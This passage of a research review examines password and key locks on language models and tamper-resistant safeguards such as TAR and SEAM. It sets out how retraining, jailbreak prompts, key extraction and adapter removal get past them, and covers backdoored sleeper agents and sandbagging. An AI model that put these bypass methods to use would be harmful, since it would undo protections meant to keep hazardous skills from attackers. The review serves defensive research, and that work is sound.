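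Circuit breaking may therefore make the lock harder to bypass in some models. How much harder depends on the model, how the developer applies circuit breaking, and what training the opponent chooses. None of these tests shows that bypassing the lock takes nearly as much effort as relearning the skill.

### Why Sleeper Agents seemed to show the opposite

*Sleeper Agents*, another well-known study from 2024, appears to contradict these results. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt and then to do something harmful. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the harmful behavior persisted through standard safety training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Even training against prompts designed to provoke bad behavior did not reliably remove it, and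 sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely and so hide the behavior better. A reader could conclude that triggers are hard to train away and that a lock made from one should last.

The difference lies in what the trainers could see. A model might write safe programs unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, in which case it adds a security hole. A trainer who does not know the phrase gives the model ordinary prompts and gets safe programs back. Training corrects errors, and these programs contain almost none. The rule for the secret phrase plays no part in producing them, so training leaves it unchanged.

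Suppose a model writes bad programs unless the prompt contains the password. When the opponent gives it ordinary prompts, the bad behavior appears in every answer. The opponent has a good program to compare with each answer, so training produces large errors exactly where the lock takes effect. The opponent does not have to teach the model to program, because the weights already contain the ability to write better programs.

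Roger and Greenblatt, who worked on the password-lock experiments, call their models "reverse backdoors" for this reason. Someone trying to remove a password lock wants to change how the model behaves without the password, so they don't need to have it, whereas the safety trainer in *Sleeper Agents* wants to change how the model behaves when a trigger is present, without having that trigger.

The opponent also doesn't need to remove every trace of the lock. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that training can stop a model from acting on a trigger while the model still recognizes it. This would worry someone trying to clean a sabotaged model, because the behavior might return, but an opponent who only wants virology answers has no reason to care whether the model still recognizes the password.

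The persistence that Hubinger and colleagues found could still be useful to a developer. An honest user who adapts the model to a minority language gives it no virology examples, so a narrow virology lock would probably remain in place, and the user would not unknowingly pass on an unlocked model. But a lock that survives this kind of training may still fail against someone who trains the model to remove it.

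### When outsiders have no good answers

Retraining works this well when the opponent has correct answers to train on. Greenblatt and colleagues also retrained the locked models on examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often makes mistakes. The locked models became better than Llama 7B, but in many cases they still performed far worse than they did with the password, and adding examples did not close the gap.

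An opponent without good examples may still be able to recognize a good answer. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 solutions per round, a program checked them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the best 64. A run of 50 rounds, or 32,000 solutions, took about three hours on one chip. The method recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining errors, provided that the locked model sometimes gave correct answers. In math, a model that imitated Pythia 1B rarely found a correct solution, so there was little to reward. When the lock made a model produce random text, reinforcement learning failed completely.

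This suggests that making the public model useless at virology, rather than mediocre, would stop an opponent who relies only on rewards. Opponents could still train on correct examples, since models locked to produce random text needed only slightly more of them to unlock than the other locked models did. A few mediocre examples can also get reinforcement learning started, and in the 2024 experiments this combination often worked faster than rewards alone.

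The examples do not have to come from a stronger model either. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning could not unlock a version of Qwen3 14B with a coding lock, but that fine-tuning it on filtered answers from Qwen3 4B, a much smaller model, restored its full performance within about 100 training steps. The contrast with Llama 7B is probably due to the filtering, which keeps the weaker model's correct answers.

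A password lock is most promising for skills whose good answers are unpublished and hard to check. Anyone can check a program by running it, but checking a new virology procedure may require a laboratory, trained staff and weeks of time. An opponent who has all of these needs the model less. The lock would offer little protection for textbook virology, because the textbook contains the examples needed to retrain the model.

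Even for rare skills, the developer would have to worry about what key holders publish. In the 2024 experiments, training on the strong model's answers worked best, bringing the locked models close to the level they reached with the password on every task. If a vetted laboratory keeps its key secret but publishes a few of the model's answers in a paper's appendix, those may be all the examples an opponent needs for retraining.

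## SudoLM, key prompts and Locket: locks designed for access control

Greenblatt and colleagues built password locks to study hidden skills, not to control who could use a model. Other researchers have used the same mechanism for access control, with the password serving as a key that the developer gives to authorized users. Their experiments show that a key can separate users who have it from those who don't, as long as nobody retrains the model. The latest of these designs, Locket, uses no key and keeps the weights on the provider's server.

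### SudoLM

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) wanted a single model that would discuss prescription drugs with doctors but refuse to do so with anyone else. Their paper, *SudoLM*, divides what a model knows into public knowledge, which anyone can ask about, and privileged knowledge, which requires a key.

The key is a string of ten tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Liu and colleagues draw the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary, which makes the key hard to guess and unlikely to appear in an ordinary question. One of their keys begins "nuevaidge Formula produce". The user puts the key in the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the conversation. The position matters. When the researchers put the key in the question instead, a fine-tuned model described it as a puzzling mix of languages.

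The training data consist of prompts with two possible answers, one preferred and one rejected. Each medical question can appear with or without the key. A detailed reply is preferred over a refusal when the key is present, and the preference is reversed when it is absent. For public questions, the helpful answer is always preferred.

Liu and colleagues train on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. For each pair, the training program reduces

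loss = −log σ(β [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

Here w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one. The model in training gives them the probabilities p(w) and p(l), while a frozen copy made before training gives them p₀(w) and p₀(l). The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may differ from the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49 with β at 0.1. The two forms of a medical question differ only in the key, so the model can reduce its loss on both only by making its answer depend on the key.

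### What the SudoLM tests found

Liu and colleagues locked Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. In one experiment, they locked medical knowledge, using about 7,300 patient questions from an online forum, with doctors' replies. In the other, they taught each model 4,000 facts about 200 invented authors, then locked the 400 facts about 20 of them.

The medical lock worked almost perfectly. All three models answered every question they should have, and their precision of at least 99.5 percent implies that they answered fewer than 1 percent of the medical questions that came without the key. The lock did little harm to performance. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 65.2 to 63.9 percent. With the key, its medical answers scored 92.5 out of 100, slightly above the 91.8 of a model with the same medical training but no lock.

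The accuracy of 95 to 98 percent overstates how well the lock on the invented authors worked, because most of the test questions were public and a model that ignored the key and answered everything would have scored 91 percent. The published precision and recall figures imply that, without the key, Llama 2 7B answered about 69 of the 400 locked questions, Llama 3 about 43 and Llama 2 13B about 5. Llama 2 7B's leak rate of about 17 percent might be tolerable for a lock on a paid feature, but not for one on virology knowledge.

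The invented authors are also the more realistic test of a secret, because the ordinary Llama 3, which anyone can download, doesn't contain the facts about them. Its medical answers already scored 81.2, so an opponent could use it instead of the locked medical model and lose only about 11 points.

Liu and colleagues did not test whether retraining opens SudoLM's lock. El Feghali and colleagues group SudoLM with password locks and key prompts because all three make the key part of the input, which lets an opponent fine-tune the model to behave as if the key were there. Fine-tuning on a handful of correct answers opened most of the password locks in the 2024 experiments, and nothing in SudoLM's training is designed to prevent this. DPO changes which answer the model prefers, but the model must still be able to give key holders the detailed answer.

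### Key prompts and wake words

Unlike SudoLM, which locks one subject, the key prompt of Tang and colleagues (2024) locks the whole model. As El Feghali and colleagues describe it, the model refuses all instructions unless the prompt contains the key. This would suit a company that wants to stop all unlicensed use of a model, but not a developer who wants the public to have a general assistant. According to *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025), the key prompt locks effectively and the correct key restores the original performance, but someone with the weights can reactivate the locked model by fine-tuning it.

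*Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different risk, that an employee will leak the access code to a company's model. The company has paid a provider to fine-tune the model on the company's private data and uses it over the internet, so a stranger with the code could use it too. Su and colleagues trained models to answer only when a question began with a wake phrase such as "Hey! SylphicMind!", where SylphicMind is the model's name. They added the phrase to 90 percent of the training questions and kept the correct answers. For the other 10 percent, they left out the phrase and changed the answer to "Sorry, I don't know."

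The tests covered six open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Without the phrase, most of the open-weight models answered fewer than 5 percent of questions, although one answered 14 percent on one test. GPT-4o mini answered 1 percent of multiple-choice questions but 19 percent of medical questions in conversation. With the phrase, the models usually scored within a few points of models with ordinary fine-tuning.

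Su and colleagues also tried to open the locks with the wrong words. When the wake word was "Vivid", the synonyms "Bright", "Lively" and "Vibrant" worked almost every time, and even the unrelated word "Spark" worked on a third of questions. When the wake word was the invented name "SylphicMind", unrelated words never worked, and Su and colleagues conclude that invented names are safer. But "EtherealMind" opened that lock on 99.8 percent of questions, so the model had not learned to require the exact name.

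The training data probably explain this. The models were trained on questions with the correct phrase and questions with no phrase, but none with a wrong phrase, so little in their training depended on the exact wording. Greenblatt and colleagues had added wrong passwords to most of their weak examples for this reason.

Su and colleagues argue that a leaked wake phrase would still protect the owner, because a thief running a rival service would have to include the owner's name in every request. But the thief's software could add the phrase automatically, and customers would never see it.

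### How hard a key is to guess

A random key is far harder to guess than a wake word. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the number of possible ten-token keys is

32,000¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁴⁵

That is 10 × log₂(32,000), or about 150 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, and cryptographers generally regard 128 bits as safe from guessing. An opponent who could try a billion keys a second would need about 2 × 10²⁸ years on average. A key that is one word from a dictionary of 100,000 has about 17 bits, and an opponent making one guess a second could try every word in 28 hours.

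This arithmetic assumes that only the exact key works. Liu and colleagues tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens), and the models refused every time. They conclude that the lock requires an exact match. But all the wrong keys were random strings, which would almost never share a token with the real key in the same position, so the test can't show whether a nearly correct key would work.

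Research on backdoors gives reason to check whether inputs other than the exact key can unlock a model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a method for finding triggers without prior knowledge of them. Microsoft also found that partial, corrupted or approximate versions of a trigger often activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute trigger words also worked on backdoored versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.

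Even a lock that accepted partly correct keys could withstand blind guessing. If any string with five of the ten tokens in the right places opened it, guessing one would be about as hard as guessing a 67-bit key, and would take about four million years at a million guesses a second. But someone with the weights can measure how likely the model is to answer rather than refuse. If each correct token raised that probability noticeably, they could find the key one token at a time, in at most 10 × 32,000 = 320,000 tries. Nobody has reported whether correct tokens have this effect in SudoLM.

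A model may also reveal its key through memorized training examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples used to train the backdoor, and that standard methods for extracting memorized text can recover those examples. According to Khilar, the best scanner of this kind detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. The scanner's users did not know whether a model had a backdoor, whereas someone attacking a license lock knows that there is a key and what it unlocks.

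Searches for a trigger can fail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The search found phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor. A string of random tokens may be even harder to find because it has no related phrases to guide the search.

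An opponent who can retrain the model doesn't need the key, and one who knows a careless key holder can ask for it. SudoLM's key is plain text that a laboratory has to include with every request. If the laboratory puts the key in the system prompt of a chat program for its staff, a user may be able to get the model to repeat it.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a leaked key would expose the privileged knowledge, and they call for secure key management. All authorized users of their model share one fixed key, so a leaked copy would not show who had leaked it. Changing the key means retraining the model, which *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) notes is true of all keys that developers embed through training data. The old key would still open every copy of the old weights.

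### Locket

Locket, by He and colleagues, is designed for chatbot providers that might charge separately for features such as math or writing database queries, instead of selling one subscription to a better model. A customer who has not paid for math should get a refusal when asking a math question.

Locket argues that passwords are a poor way to sell access to individual model features, because customers can share them and attackers may guess them or extract them from the model. A provider that locks features by fine-tuning the whole model also has to retrain it for each new feature or customer, which can undo earlier locks or damage other skills.

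Locket locks features with adapters instead of a password. The base model has every feature, and for each one the provider trains an adapter, a small LoRA correction to the weights, that makes the model refuse questions about that feature. When a customer logs in, the server looks up which features they have paid for and attaches the adapters for the rest. This takes about a second. Each adapter has 120 to 130 million parameters, less than 2 percent of the model's total.

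A refusal is of little use if a cleverly worded prompt can get around it. He and colleagues therefore use latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. For each locked question x, the training program looks for a small change δ to the activations that does the most to make the model answer. It then adjusts the adapter to make the model refuse in spite of that change, by reducing

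loss = −log p(refusal | x, δ) − log(1 − p(answer | x, δ))

The first term shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely, and the second shrinks as the useful answer becomes less likely. The program limits the size of δ, since a large enough change could make the model produce almost anything. A separate term penalizes changes the adapter makes to the model's replies in ordinary conversations.

Most customers need several adapters at once, but adding them together made the models refuse everything, sometimes with a string of "Sorry, sorry". Locket prevents this by limiting the strength of the combined correction in each layer. It measures strength by the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input. The limit is the norm of the strongest single adapter multiplied by a setting τ. For example, suppose two adapters have norms of 3 and 4, their sum has a norm of 6, and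 τ is 0.8. The limit is then 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so Locket multiplies the sum by 3.2/6, or about 0.53.

### How Locket performed

He and colleagues tested Locket on DeepSeek-Math 7B, DeepSeek-Coder 7B and Llama 3 8B with four features: math, database queries, summarizing and general knowledge. The models scored zero on the locked features in every combination. Scores on unlocked features fell by at most 7 percentage points. The largest drop was in Llama 3's math score, which fell by a quarter, from 28 to 21 percent. They attribute this drop to math questions in the general-knowledge data.

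They then attacked the locks with four methods for writing prompts that get around refusals. For comparison, they built a password lock that works much like a key prompt, making the model refuse without the password. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the four methods.

| Feature locked in DeepSeek-Math 7B | Attacks that succeeded against the password lock | Attacks that succeeded against Locket |
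|---|---|---|
| Math | 57 to 95% | 0 to 5% |
| Database queries | 82 to 97% | 0 to 5% |
| Summarizing | 25 to 88% | 0 to 4% |
| General knowledge | 12 to 89% | 2 to 4% |

An attack counted as a success if the reply contained no refusal words such as "sorry", even if the answer was wrong, so the rates overstate how much useful work an attacker would get. The gap is still very large, and it means that some password locks fail against people who can only type prompts. However, the evaluators who examined Taylor and colleagues' locked models without retraining them made little progress.

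When He and colleagues used passwords to lock both math and database queries in DeepSeek-Math, the model still scored 35 percent in math without the password, close to its original 40. Locking only math in Llama 3 cut its score on database queries from 88 percent to 1. SudoLM caused no comparable drop in Llama 3's general knowledge, probably because its training included public questions that the model had to keep answering. Much of the damage may therefore come from how He and colleagues built their comparison lock.

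When Locket locked six or seven features in DeepSeek-Math, the model still answered up to 12 percent of the questions in some locked subjects. Its score in philosophy, which was unlocked, fell from 49 to 34 percent.

### What happens without the server

All these results assume that customers can only send prompts to the provider's server. He and colleagues say that someone with the weights can reactivate locked features by fine-tuning, and that their setting rules this out. An attacker may practice on a copy of the locked model, but the final attack has to work as a prompt sent to the server.

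If the virology developer published the base model with a Locket adapter beside it, an opponent would not load the adapter. A description of one adapter on the hosting site FriendliAI recommends a strength of 0.7 for the general-knowledge lock. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can turn the lock off by setting the strength to zero, much as users removed Stable Diffusion's image filter.

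The developer could instead add the adapter to the weights permanently and publish only the result. An opponent would then have no separate part to remove, but could still retrain the model. Locket is trained to resist changes to its activations while it answers a prompt, but not changes to its weights, and nobody has measured how much retraining it would withstand. The vetted laboratories would also need a way to undo the lock. The developer could send them the adapter to subtract from the weights, and the adapter would then serve as a weight key of about 240 megabytes. El Feghali and colleagues object that distributing trained parameters securely becomes impractical as models grow and developers add more levels of access.

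*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) also relies on a server. It gives separate keys to users with general, coding and math roles, but assumes that an attacker does not control a secret on the server. The paper describes the method as access control rather than cryptographic secrecy.

With a hosted lock, the provider decides at each login what a customer can use, and can close an account that someone has shared. The Locket paper suggests that the same method could release features gradually to different groups, or unlock medical and legal advice only where regulators have approved it. All of this depends on control that a developer gives up by publishing the weights. Locket can therefore enforce a subscription, but it does not help the virology laboratories that have to run the model on their own machines.

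For downloaded weights, a prompt key could still help enforce a commercial license. A company that wants to stay within the law might overlook a license clause, but it could hardly retrain a locked model by accident, so retraining would be good evidence that it knew it lacked permission. This would not be enough for the virology developer, whose opponent is a stranger who does not expect to be identified or sued.

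## TAR and later attempts to make safeguards survive retraining

Fine-tuning has broken most of the prompt-key locks that researchers have tested it on, often with very few examples. A developer who wants to publish a locked model therefore needs a safeguard that survives retraining. Most researchers working on such safeguards try to keep a harmful capability from everyone, without using keys. This is simpler than keeping it from everyone except a few dozen laboratories.

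### How TAR works

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in which the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts its weights until the attacks stop working.

TAR starts from an ordinary safeguard. To restrict hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B so that hazardous text produced random noise in its activations. This safeguard does not last on its own. It cut the model's score on a biosecurity test from 70.5 to 27.3 percent, but fine-tuning attacks brought the score back to an average of 61.6. TAR then repeats four steps, 750 times in these experiments:

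1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure, at several points along the way, whether the safeguard still works on hazardous text that the attack did not use.
3. Calculate which change to the copy's weights would make the safeguard work better.
4. Apply that change to the original weights, along with a correction that protects ordinary abilities, and discard the copy.

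In the last two steps, TAR finds the best change for the copy and applies it to the original, on the assumption that it will help there too. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects a copy 64 training steps later would take too much computing.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimize

λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks. L_TR is low if the safeguard has survived. L_retain is low if the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations are close to those it had before this training. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts. Tamirisa and colleagues set λ₁ to 4 (3 for chemical security) and λ₂ to 1.

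The choice of L_TR was crucial. Henderson and colleagues had tried to maximize the attacker's error in their earlier work on self-destructing models. When Tamirisa and colleagues tested that goal, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack, then quickly fell. They switched to maximizing the attacked copy's uncertainty, so L_TR is lowest when the copy assigns equal probability to every possible next token. This eventually kept the attacker's error high for the whole simulated attack.

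### What the TAR tests found

In the tests, the attacker has the weights and can run up to a few thousand training steps, but doesn't have a large part of the computing power that went into the original model. Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25 percent. They cover expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for anything dangerous.

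They attacked the biosecurity safeguard in 26 settings and the other two in 24 settings each, with three runs per setting. The settings differed in training data, learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and other details. By default, each attack lasted 500 steps, usually with 64 passages per step, or 32,000 passages in total.

| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
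|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, unprotected model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Hazardous knowledge with TAR, before attacks | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| Hazardous knowledge with TAR, average after attacks | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same average for LLMU, an earlier method | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| General knowledge, unprotected model | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge with TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

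This was a large improvement over LLMU, which had the best average after attacks of the four other methods compared. TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A developer can keep more of that knowledge by choosing a weaker safeguard. Setting λ₁ to 1 instead of 4 gave the biosecurity model a general knowledge score of 62.5 percent, but raised its average hazardous knowledge score after attacks to 39.9.

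The averages are a weaker measure of a lock's strength than they seem, because an opponent needs only one attack setting that works. TAR was less reliable against attacks that trained small adapters, such as LoRA, and against some learning rates not used in its training. Only two of the attack settings for each subject used adapters, so they hardly affect the average, but many opponents would choose LoRA because it needs the least hardware.

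TAR also seems to protect against particular attacks better than against retraining in general. One type of attack had broken earlier versions, restoring the biosecurity score to 58.7 percent. After Tamirisa and colleagues added that type to the simulated attacks, the score after such an attack fell to 29.7 percent. A developer can therefore repair a known weakness, but only before release.

Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to protect a model's refusals of harmful requests, with weaker results. After retraining, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. The protected model was also worse at conversation, scoring 6.3 out of 10 instead of 8.1. These results are relevant to SudoLM and similar locks, which also rely on refusals to keep out people without a key.

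Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed in the abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that adversaries could not remove TAR's safeguards even after thousands of fine-tuning steps. In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, they changed this to hundreds. After the first release, they had found a bug that made their test attacks present examples only in orders already used in TAR's training. Once they fixed it, TAR still resisted attacks consistently for 500 steps, but the results of 1,000-step attacks varied from run to run.

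Honest users can still adapt a TAR model to an unrelated subject. Fine-tuning the biosecurity version on economics raised its economics score from 59.7 to 64.7 percent, while its score on hazardous knowledge rose by only 2 points. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on data that include some of the restricted material may make the whole model perform poorly. A company adapting the virology developer's model to medical notes could damage it by accident if the notes included such material.

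### Models that self-destruct

TAR models tend to lose general ability when they resist an attack. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes a method called SEAM that is intended to produce this effect on purpose. It prepares a model so that training it for harm damages its other abilities.

SEAM relies on gradients. The gradient of a model's error is the direction in which small changes to the weights increase that error fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for ordinary ones. If an attacker takes a small training step of size η on harmful examples, the model's error on ordinary tasks changes by about

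−η · |g_h| · |g_b| · cos(g_h, g_b)

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A negative cosine makes the whole expression positive, so each step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. SEAM trains for this by minimizing

L = L_ul + α · L_up + β · cos(g_h, g_b)

The first term moves the model away from harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. The second trains the model to refuse harmful requests and helps keep it stable. Wang and colleagues used 4,000 harmful and 4,000 ordinary examples, with α at 1 and β at 0.01. When they removed the cosine term, attacks no longer damaged the model's general ability.

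In the main tests of SEAM on Llama 2 7B, gentle retraining did not restore harmful answers, and aggressive retraining cut the model's average score on general tests from about 51 percent to below 30, close to guessing on some of them. An unprotected model under similar attacks gave harmful answers and kept nearly all of its ability. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the harmfulness score exceeds 10 percent while the general score stays above 30. No attack in their main comparison met that standard. When they trained SEAM on some categories of harm and attacked it with others, the gentlest attack narrowly met it, with a harmfulness score of 11.7 and a general score of 49.7.

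SEAM cost honest users very little in these tests:

| Task after ordinary fine-tuning | Unprotected model | SEAM model |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Sorting news articles by topic | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| School math problems | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| Following general instructions | 40.4% | 43.7% |

Before any fine-tuning, SEAM lowered the average score on general tests by only 0.8 points. When a fifth of the examples in a user's fine-tuning data were harmful, the SEAM model kept its general ability and had a harmfulness score of 9.5 percent, compared with 76.6 percent for the unprotected model. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on 2,000 prompts that sound sensitive but are harmless. The SEAM model then wrongly refused 8 percent of safe questions, compared with 14 percent for the unprotected model.

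A virology lock would be a harder case because ordinary biology and restricted virology share vocabulary, facts and methods, whereas film reviews have little in common with the harmful examples. Making the gradients from ordinary biology and restricted virology point in opposite directions might be difficult, and could make the model collapse when a hospital trains it on infection records. Nobody seems to have tested this. Wang and colleagues also leave attacks designed to preserve a model's abilities, and tests on very large models, to future work.

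Self-destruction is also a weak deterrent when the weights are public. Wang and colleagues found that a collapsed model is extremely hard to restore, but an opponent can make another copy of the original file and try different settings, losing only the computing time already spent.

### Making all retraining expensive

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, doubt that a developer can train a model to resist training. The developer has to use gradients to find weights that gradients can't usefully improve, and the attacker can calculate the same gradients. As an illustration, they tried to make a small network that reads handwritten digits harder to train while keeping its answers the same. Suitable weights existed, because the researchers could construct them by hand, but training never reached them with any combination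 of 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates. The network was tiny and the penalties only approximated resistance to fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't prove that methods like TAR must fail.

DLR-Lock makes a model harder to retrain by changing its structure. A program that trains a model normally has to keep each layer's activations, because it works backward through the layers to calculate the gradients, whereas a program that only runs the model can discard them once the next layer has used them. DLR-Lock replaces certain blocks of the model with long stacks of thin layers that give nearly the same output and have about the same number of parameters. Training the model then takes much more memory and time, while running it takes only a little more than before.

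Sakamoto and colleagues define the strength of such a defense by a factor κ:

cost of adapting the protected model ≥ κ × cost of adapting the original

The compute needed for adaptation is measured in chip-hours and includes the attacker's failed trials. For simple fine-tuning, the paper calculates that κ grows at least in proportion to the ratio of the original layers' width to the thin layers' width. The paper also tests several ways around the defense, including LoRA, and none made adaptation possible with little compute again.

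DLR-Lock makes all training more demanding, whether harmful or harmless. An opponent can't avoid this by choosing different data, but it also burdens someone adapting the model to a minority language.

Adding DLR-Lock to a password lock would probably help very little, because κ multiplies a retraining cost that is already tiny. With κ at 100, the one-hour runs that opened Greenblatt and colleagues' locks would take 100 hours and cost a few hundred dollars, far less than the $100,000 cost of relearning in the earlier virology example.

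### What outside tests found

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and a similar defense and found both much easier to remove than the original tests had suggested. They concluded that the restricted knowledge was still in the weights. They also found that a revised TAR model had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions, which the virology developer could hardly accept in a general assistant meant for students and doctors.

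Qi and colleagues advise developers to state exactly which attacks a safeguard can withstand, and compare this to the ratings of safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating would make claims about model locks easier to check, but it would offer less reassurance because someone with a copy of the weights can work on them for months, while a burglar may have to leave before the police arrive.

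Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *TamperBench*, a broader comparison of 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defenses. They tuned each attack to each model and counted it only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general test. Every model's worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's general test score from about 0.45 to 0.18. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

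Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defenses and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2 percent harmful data. On one model, a defense called Booster cut the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defenses may therefore protect honest users who have a few bad examples in their data, even if they don't stop a determined opponent. The tests measured whether models would answer harmful requests, not whether they had lost dangerous knowledge, so the results apply most directly to locks that make a model refuse.

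Testing a model only before and after an attack can also miss what happens in between, so *TamperTest*, a 2026 testing framework, tracks safety and general ability throughout retraining. For a lock, this could show whether an attacker can stop retraining at a point where the restricted skill has returned and the rest of the model still works.

Attackers may not need to retrain a model to get past its safeguards. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that attacks without any fine-tuning got harmful answers from models with TAR or SEAM in 16 to 96 percent of cases. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that safeguards meant to withstand retraining, including a self-destructive one, broke easily under attacks that take fewer resources.

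Kuo and colleagues propose Abliteration-Resistant Tuning, which developers can add to existing defenses to make them more resistant to these attacks. It reduced the attacks' success rates by 10 to 20 percent, so many would still succeed.

A safeguard that withstands 500 steps of fine-tuning adds little protection if an attacker can get the same answers without fine-tuning. The risk is greatest when the weights still contain the capability and the model only refuses to use it, as with a prompt-key lock.

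### Why a key makes the problem harder

No one seems to have published a keyed lock for a language model that was trained against simulated retraining, as TAR's safeguards were. The circuit-broken password locks come closest, and their results were mixed. The abstract of *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* lists tests of usefulness, separation between keys, and speed, but not of resistance to retraining. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on governing open-weight models, recommends research on TAR and on Deep-Lock, which would encrypt parameters with a key. It treats them as separate measures and calls both early-stage.

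The two goals conflict because a key holder needs the skill to stay intact. Suppose x is a virology question and k is a prompt key. A lock that resists retraining would have to meet two conditions:

- with the published weights θ, the model answers k + x well;
- with any weights that an opponent can cheaply reach from θ, the model answers x badly.

TAR only has to make its safeguard survive retraining. It first scrambles the model's activations on the restricted subject, then makes the scrambling hard to undo. Vetted laboratories therefore lose access to the model's skill in that subject along with everyone else.

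The first condition keeps a working virology skill in the public file. An opponent then only has to teach the model to treat x as it already treats k + x. This can be a small change, since Le and colleagues found that a locked model's activations with and without the password differ mainly along a few directions. The developer would have to block every change to the weights that imitates the key and takes little compute, while keeping the key itself working. Training against simulated attacks might block some of these changes, but the results for TAR suggest that others would remain.

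Key holders may also want to retrain the model. A virology laboratory would naturally fine-tune it on its own unpublished results, but TAR and SEAM cannot distinguish such data from an attack. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* partly addresses this problem for keyed locks. According to the paper, fine-tuning weakens earlier locks by changing parameters that their designs treat as fixed. In its own design, authorized users change only the parameters that make up the key, so the public part stays locked. The paper leaves large language models to future work.

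Removing the skill from the public file would resolve the conflict, but a prompt key would then have nothing to unlock. The same is true if the developer filters the subject out of the training data, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does. The laboratories would then need a weight key that supplies the missing skill.

TAR adjusts all of the model's roughly 8 billion weights, so a weight key that reverses the changes would take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, as much as the model itself. Sending each laboratory this key would have no advantage over sending the unprotected model, and a single leak would defeat the defense. A practical weight key would have to change far fewer weights, and the public model would still have to lack a usable virology skill without it.

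## Tiered Language Models: a key that rearranges the weights

In June 2026, El Feghali and colleagues proposed the Tiered Language Model (TLM), a design whose weight key is small enough to attach to an email. The key is a list of parts of the model to swap with one another, covering about 5 percent of the parameters, and contains no weights itself. Anyone who loads the published file gets the public model. A key holder can swap the listed parts to get a second model with extra abilities, made from the same weights.

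A password-locked model sends every prompt through the same network, with or without the password, so an attacker can unlock it by shifting its activations slightly. The public version of a TLM never runs the private arrangement of weights, so retraining may not be able to unlock it through a similarly small shift. The first tests support this idea, but they used very small models and attacked only one kind of capability.

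### Exchanging parts between layers

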